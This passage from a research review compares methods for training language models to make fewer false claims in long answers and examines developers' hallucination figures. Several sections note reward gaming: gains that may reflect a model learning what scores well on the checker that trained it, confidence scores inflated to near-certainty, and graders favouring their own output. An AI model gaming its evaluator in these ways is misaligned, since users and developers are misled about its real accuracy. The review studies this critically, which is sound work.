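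VeriScore supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so the gain may partly reflect the model learning what scores well on VeriScore. The method also seems to help with short answers, since Luo and colleagues report better results on PopQA and GPQA even though the training prompts called for long answers.

### Refusing to answer at all

The abstention rows in the table come from training a model to decline when it is likely to be wrong. This can work well on short questions, as Binary RAR's results on PopQA suggest, but it did very badly here. Even precision fell, presumably because Luo and colleagues counted a refusal as zero. If they did, and if the answers Qwen3-8B gave were at least as precise as before, it must have refused nearly half of the prompts or more. FActScore leaves refusals out of its average, so the same model's precision could have risen under that metric.

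Counting refusals as zero is harsh, but a model that declines to write a biography does withhold everything it knows about the person, whereas declining a short question withholds only one fact. In the earlier example with 20 candidate claims, a model that could only write all of them or none should refuse once the penalty for an error is about three times the reward for a correct claim. It would then withhold ten claims that each had at least a 90% chance of being true.

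Refusing to write a biography makes sense when none of the claims the model could make is likely enough to be true, for example because it doesn't recognize the name. Otherwise, in long answers, the model has to leave out individual claims that are too likely to be false.

### Why the re-test disagrees with earlier results

Neither the VeriScore reward nor Binary RAR improved Qwen3-8B much in this re-test, although Chen, Asai and colleagues had reported large gains from both with the same model.

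| Qwen3-8B, precision on biographies | Untrained | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 23.8% | 48.3% | 54.2% |
| Re-test | 30.7% | 29.7% | 29.6% |

These figures are for precision alone, so the combined score can't explain the disagreement. The original gain would also have appeared in F1@K. With $K$ at 14, for example, the original study's claim counts for biographies give an F1@K of 40% before Binary RAR and 62% after. In the re-test, F1@K stayed at about 40%.

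The two teams also checked claims differently. Chen, Asai and colleagues compared them with documents about the person, while Luo and colleagues used VeriScore's web search with GPT-5. But the two methods scored the untrained model within 7 points of each other, so the change of method is unlikely to explain why a 30-point gain disappeared.

More likely, the re-test's training changed the model less. Precision and recall on biographies each moved by about a point under Binary RAR, whereas the original training removed more than half of the claims. Luo and colleagues give the reward formulas for these baselines but not the prompts, the number of steps or the weight of the KL penalty. Chen, Asai and colleagues had found that results depend heavily on that weight. The re-test is therefore a reason to doubt that the method works without careful tuning, but it doesn't refute the original result.

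For Llama 3.1 8B, both rewards raised F1@K by more than 6 points, entirely by increasing recall. The Meta team that developed the VeriScore reward had reported gains in precision as well. The hardest FACTORY prompts, which both teams used, may explain why their results differ.

| Llama 3.1 8B, precision on the hardest FACTORY prompts | Before | After VeriScore reward |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's study | 22.2% | 54.8% |
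| Re-test | 58.9% | 50.1% |

The results are very far apart before training but fairly close after it. One possible reason is that Luo and colleagues first taught Llama to reason before answering, and may have measured their starting point after that step. Meta's model also gained precision from its own version of this step. Using GPT-5 as the verifier may have contributed too, and checking the same saved answers with both verifiers would show how much.

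### A price for every claim

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, make the trade-off between precision and content explicit. Their method, CURE, trains a model to reason about a question and then list the claims it might include, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. For a list of $N$ claims, where $z_k$ is 1 if claim $k$ is correct and 0 if not, the reward is

$$r=\sum_{k=1}^{N}(z_k-\epsilon)$$

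provided that the list is relevant, checkable and faithful to the reasoning. Otherwise the reward is −1. The constant $\epsilon$ is a price for each claim. A claim with probability $p$ of being correct adds $p-\epsilon$ on average, so at the main setting of 0.6 it is worth listing if it is more than 60% likely to be true. Kang and colleagues' scoring has the same threshold. With $\epsilon=1$, a correct claim earns nothing and a false one loses a point, so the model can never gain by listing a claim. Liu and Wang found that this setting made it too conservative.

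A second control can be adjusted without retraining the model. The user or developer sets a confidence threshold, and CURE drops every claim with confidence below it. The model then writes an answer from the remaining claims and shows its confidence beside each one. A higher threshold makes the answer more cautious.

This works only if the confidence scores are informative. Liu and Wang first tried to train accuracy and confidence with a single reward, but the model learned to be confident about nearly everything, with about 95% of its scores above 0.9. They therefore trained confidence separately, using DPO on pairs of outputs that made the same claims with different confidence scores. When they later trained accuracy, they applied the reward only to the words of the claims so that it wouldn't directly change the confidence scores.

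With Llama 3.1 8B, precision rose from 74.5% to 90.2% on LongFact and from 45.7% to 65.9% on biographies. These comparisons are somewhat uneven because VeriScore scored the trained model's own list of claims but extracted the untrained model's claims from ordinary text. The training also rewarded claims that are easy to check, and the model could introduce errors when it turns its list into prose.

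Liu and Wang measured coverage on FactRBench, a test with reference facts, and report that CURE's coverage stayed competitive with the untrained model's. In their plot of coverage against precision for different settings, CURE does better than the untrained model on both. However, the coverage comes from FactRBench and the precision is an average over three other tests, so the two weren't measured on the same answers.

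The confidence scores are also only moderately good at separating true claims from false ones. In biographies, a randomly chosen true claim scored higher than a randomly chosen false one 67.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the scores of true and false claims followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that removed half of the false claims would also remove about a quarter of the true ones. Out of 100 biography claims, 66 of them true, it would remove about 17 true claims and 17 false ones.

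### When the shorter answer is better

A shorter answer is better if the missing text was false, repetitive or irrelevant. After training with Binary RAR, Qwen3-8B wrote shorter answers to the general requests in AlpacaEval and won 59.3% of comparisons, against 59.4% before. In the same study, training with the VeriScore reward lowered the model's length-adjusted win rate from 54.7% to 42.2%, and Chen, Asai and colleagues found that the model had begun to write vaguer, more general text. Fewer errors did not make up for the loss of detail. A language model judged these comparisons and may not notice a missing fact, so the win rates can't replace a measure of coverage.

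If a shorter answer leaves out true and relevant claims, the better length depends on how the reader will use the answer. One false number may seriously harm someone who relies on the answer for a drug dose without checking it, so a short answer that sends them to a pharmacist would be better. A historian looking for names to search for in an archive can discard the wrong ones, so a missing name is worse for them than a false one.

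Omissions are also harder to notice than errors. A reader can look up a date that seems wrong, but has no reason to look up an event the answer never mentions. This is an argument for penalizing omissions, which rewards based only on precision or support don't do. Showing a doubtful claim with a low confidence score is sometimes better than removing it, if readers understand the score.

### Who should set the exchange rate

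Every reward for long answers weighs errors against omissions, even if nobody chose the weights deliberately. In the reward that combines support, checklist and preference, covering one more of ten required points adds 0.032, while keeping the answer free of unsupported sentences adds 0.5. If a judge credits the point whether or not it is true, and the rest of the answer is certain to be fully supported, including the point raises the expected reward only if it is more than about 94% likely to be true. If the rest has only a 20% chance of being fully supported, the threshold falls to 68%. If it has a 5% chance, including any guess raises the expected reward. The reward therefore does little to discourage further errors in an answer that probably already contains one, which is hard to justify from a reader's point of view.

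The choice of metric also affects how many errors are acceptable in exchange for more correct content. Luo and colleagues varied the share of a reasoning step's claims that must be supported for the step to count as reliable, and cut-offs of 40 to 50% gave the best F1@K. But when F1@K is 70%, adding a claim usually raises the expected score if the claim has more than a 35% chance of being supported. The best cut-off therefore probably reflects F1@K more than readers' preferences, and a metric that penalized errors more heavily would favour a higher one.

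Developers have to choose some default, and they are better placed than most users to know how often their models are wrong, but they don't know what each answer is for. If they fix a single rate in training, the historian and the patient get the same biography or the same medical advice. It would be better to let the user, or the company that builds a product on the model, adjust the threshold when the model is in use, with a stricter minimum for subjects such as medicine. Developers could also publish precision and coverage at several thresholds, measured on the same answers, so that people can see how much correct content they would lose at each setting. But if confidence scores are as weak as CURE's are on biographies, a stricter setting would still remove many true claims.

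## What developers report for released models

Most of the training experiments used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Much of the public evidence about the larger models in everyday use comes from system cards, in which developers describe how they tested a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is unusually useful because it reports results for the same models on both short questions and long answers.

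### GPT-5 and the models it replaced

For long answers, OpenAI took prompts from LongFact and FActScore and checked the answers with its own reasoning model, o3. o3 listed the factual claims in each answer that were relevant to the prompt, searched the web, and marked each claim true, false or unsure. For short answers, OpenAI used SimpleQA without web access.

The table compares o3's answers with those of its successor, gpt-5-thinking. The long-form figures come from two OpenAI charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. The rates are shares of claims for long answers and of questions for SimpleQA.

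| Test | Web access | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | Off | 5.9% | 1.1% | −81% |
| LongFact, objects | Off | 7.9% | 1.4% | −82% |
| Biographies | Off | 24.2% | 3.7% | −85% |
| LongFact, concepts | On | 4.5% | 0.7% | −84% |
| LongFact, objects | On | 5.1% | 0.8% | −84% |
| Biographies | On | 5.7% | 1.0% | −82% |
| SimpleQA | Off | 46% | 40% | −13% |

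Long-form errors fell by more than four-fifths from o3 to gpt-5-thinking, with or without web access, while wrong short answers fell by about an eighth. Most of the drop in wrong short answers came from abstention, since gpt-5-thinking declined about 5% of questions and o3 attempted virtually all of them. The share of correct short answers rose only from 54% to 55%. OpenAI doesn't report SimpleQA results with web access, but they would reveal little because models that can search answer nearly every question correctly.

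The contrast is smaller in percentage points. Errors fell by 6 points on SimpleQA and by 5 to 6.5 points on LongFact without web access. Only the biographies improved much more, by 20 points. SimpleQA also starts from a high error rate because Wei and colleagues chose hard questions for it.

OpenAI doesn't report how many claims the models made on LongFact or in biographies, so readers can't tell whether gpt-5-thinking left more out. It does report the number of correct claims per answer for prompts representative of real ChatGPT use, in *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. That number fell from 7.7 for o3 to 7.2 for gpt-5-thinking, while the share of incorrect claims fell from 12.7% to 4.5%. These averages imply about 0.8 fewer incorrect claims per answer and 0.5 fewer correct ones.

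The trade-off was worse for gpt-5-main, the fast model that succeeded GPT-4o. The share of incorrect claims fell from 12.9% to 9.6%, but the number of correct claims also fell, from 6.8 to 5.9. By the same arithmetic, gpt-5-main lost roughly two correct claims for every false one it avoided. Some of the lost claims may have been repetitive or irrelevant, but these counts don't measure that.

### Short and long errors across six models

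The link between the two formats looks even weaker when the other models in the card are included. In the next table, the long-form column is a simple average of the three error rates without web access, and the share of questions declined is calculated by subtraction.

| Model | SimpleQA, correct | SimpleQA, wrong | SimpleQA, declined | Long-form claims wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | 2.5% |
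| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% | 3.0% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 12.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 2.1% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 16.5% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 2.1% |

o3 gave fewer wrong short answers than GPT-4o but had about five times its error rate in long ones. This fits the finding by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues that reasoning models of the time made more errors in long answers. It also means that the widely repeated claim of five times fewer errors depends on an unusually weak baseline. On LongFact without web access, gpt-5-thinking was no more precise than the older GPT-4o, though it was better on biographies.

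Short-form errors fell by 5 points from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, while long-form errors rose slightly on two of the three prompt sets. OpenAI describes gpt-5-main as the model that answers most questions in the GPT-5 system, so many of the answers people received did not benefit from the large long-form gain, at least without browsing.

gpt-5-thinking-mini is the most interesting case. It answered only 22% of the short questions correctly, against 55% for gpt-5-thinking, yet the two had nearly the same error rate in long answers. It had clearly become more cautious, since it declined about half of the short questions. It probably left doubtful claims out of its long answers too, but confirming that would take the missing claim counts.

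When error rates are near 1%, the checker's own mistakes also matter. In the VeriScore audit by Amatya and colleagues, about 3% of the claims that the checker had accepted were false. If o3 had a similar flaw, it could have missed more errors than it caught. OpenAI found that the separate grader it used on ChatGPT prompts agreed with people 75% of the time, and judged from the disagreements that the grader tended to catch more real errors than they did. o3 also graded its own answers. *The FACTS Leaderboard* notes that models tend to favour their own output, and if o3 did, GPT-5's true lead is larger than the measured one.

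A model with a low error rate on these prompts can still make errors more often in other text it writes from memory. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less Than Previous Models Do* describes an outside researcher's test in which GPT-5, without internet access, got 39% of academic citations wrong, half as many as GPT-4o.

### The newer reports

OpenAI's later reports make this kind of comparison harder. In its GPT-5 system card addendum on sensitive conversations, OpenAI tested hallucination only with SimpleQA. For GPT-5.5, it used real conversations in which users had flagged errors, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's review *GPT 5.5*.

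OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also uses flagged conversations. OpenAI measures whether Astra's response contains any error and whether it repeats the specific error the user flagged. It reports substantially fewer errors than for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, especially at low reasoning settings. The hallucination section doesn't separate short answers from long ones, name the grader, give answer lengths or claim counts, or explain how OpenAI treats abstention. A response that makes no claims would presumably contain no error, and a shorter response has fewer chances to contain one.

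Choosing prompts this way can favour a new model. Suppose two models each make errors on 10% of prompts, and their errors are unrelated. If testers use only prompts that the first model tends to get wrong, the first will do badly, while the second will still fail only about 10% of the time. OpenAI took the conversations from users of its "prior models", so the size of the effect depends on how many of the flagged errors came from Sol or models that share its weaknesses. OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

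OpenAI handles length much more carefully in the same card's health tests. HealthBench grades medical answers against checklists, so a longer answer has more chances to earn points. OpenAI reports average length and adjusts the scores, subtracting points for answers above 2,000 characters and adding them for shorter ones. This adjustment can change how models rank. GPT-5.5 led Sol by 58.4 to 55.6 before the adjustment but trailed by 56.5 to 57.0 after it, because GPT-5.5's answers were about 30% longer. These scores don't measure factual precision, but a similar adjustment, or just a claim count, would make the hallucination results easier to interpret. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complaining that the card doesn't always properly explain its evaluations, including the internal hallucination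 benchmark.

The factual-recall results for Anthropic's models come from short questions. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports 70.2% correct answers on SimpleQA Verified. It also describes a test in 12 languages, built from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. On that test, 12.1% of the model's answers were wrong and 55.2% were "unsure", which leaves about a third correct. Reporting "unsure" separately lets readers apply their own penalty for errors.

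Rankings on such tests depend heavily on how the tests score a model for declining to answer. *Behold Mythos!*, from the news site DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a recall test by the company Artificial Analysis. The model ranked 15th on the part that measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, released in November 2026, leads a newer version of this test. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports a score of 54 on a scale from −100 to 100 and calls Gemini the model least likely to hallucinate. The score alone can't establish that. If the index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, a model could score 54 by getting 77% right and 23% wrong, or by getting 60% right and 6% wrong and declining the rest. This is an outside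 test of recall, so it doesn't measure the factuality of Gemini's long-form text.

### Google DeepMind's FACTS suite

*The FACTS Leaderboard* is the main published attempt to measure several kinds of factuality together. It averages four tests: short questions answered from memory, short questions answered with a search engine, long answers based on a supplied document, and questions about images. In the December 2025 results for 15 models, the rankings change a great deal from test to test. The table shows five of the models, with accuracy in percent and rank in brackets.

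| Model | Short, from memory | Short, with search | Long, from a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 (1) | 83.8 (1) | 69.0 (4) |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 (5) | 77.7 (2) | 69.6 (3) |
| o3 | 57.1 (4) | 74.8 (4) | 36.2 (14) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7 (9) | 60.0 (15) | 69.9 (2) |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 (14) | 67.9 (7) | 58.3 (7) |

A rank correlation expresses this agreement as one number, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The correlation calculated from the published scores of all 15 models is 0.28 between the long test and the short test from memory, and 0.04 between the long test and the short test with search. With so few models, a correlation below about 0.5 could easily be due to chance.

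Length does not explain all of this. The two short tests agree with each other no better, at 0.23, so where the model gets its facts also matters. FACTS has no test of long answers written from memory, which would be the natural comparison for its short questions.

Different scoring rules could also lower the agreement between the short and long tests, but abstention explains little of the disagreement. The main score for short questions gives no credit for declining to answer, which hurts GPT-5 mini because it declined 68% of them when answering from memory. It rises from 14th to 7th when only attempted questions count, but ranking all the models this way raises the correlation with the long test only to 0.34.

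In the long test, a single unsupported claim makes the whole answer count as inaccurate. To stop models from passing by writing almost nothing, the judges also fail answers that don't properly address the request, such as a summary of a document about wind energy that says wind energy is renewable and clean "but it has some challenges too". The two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, had F1 scores of only 46 and 50 out of 100 for identifying unsupported answers when tested on 320 answers that people had rated.

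FACTS also offers a partial outside check on OpenAI's comparison of o3 and GPT-5. The share of long answers that failed was 64% for o3 and 30% for GPT-5. On short questions answered from memory, GPT-5's accuracy was about a point lower than o3's, but its share of wrong answers was also lower, at roughly 31% compared with 41%. Again, the long answers improved more. However, the long test measures faithfulness to a document, and GPT-5 was one of the judges.

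Released models balance coverage and errors differently on the image questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered the essential facts in 68% of its answers and avoided contradictions in 59%, while the figures for GPT-5 were 60% and 65%. Their overall accuracy, which requires both, was close, at 46.9% and 44.1%, so it doesn't show which model is less likely to make something up.

### Why the gains have no clear cause

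OpenAI says that it focused on reducing GPT-5's hallucinations during training, among other goals, both when the model browses and when it answers from internal knowledge. It doesn't disclose the rewards, the data or how much of this training it did. It also trained GPT-5 to flatter users less and rewarded gpt-5-thinking for admitting when it couldn't complete a task. Rewarding these admissions might also reduce invented facts, although the purpose was to prevent deception. Changes in model size and pre-training data could matter too, so the 80% drop in long-form errors can't be attributed specifically to factuality training.

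TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all released within ten days. One of them, Claude Fable 5.2, has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 and always reasons before answering. More recent training data can improve a model's answers about recent events without making it less likely to make unsupported claims.

The baselines can change as well. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures may come from later versions of the older models, and it revised Astra's HealthBench scores 19 days after publication because the setup was faulty. Developers often control the grading too. Google DeepMind built FACTS and relies largely on Gemini models as judges. It has Kaggle, which Google owns, run the tests, though it keeps some questions private. For the short questions answered from memory, its researchers checked that a panel including OpenAI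 and xAI models produced the same ranking as Gemini alone.

Scores from a developer's own grader are especially concerning if the developer also used that grader in training. Mask-DPO's gain was several times larger on the checker that had supplied its training labels than on FActScore. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether GPT-5's long-form results have the same problem. OpenAI could address much of this by testing one model with and without its factuality training, on both short answers and long-form text, using an independent grader and reporting the number of correct claims in each answer.
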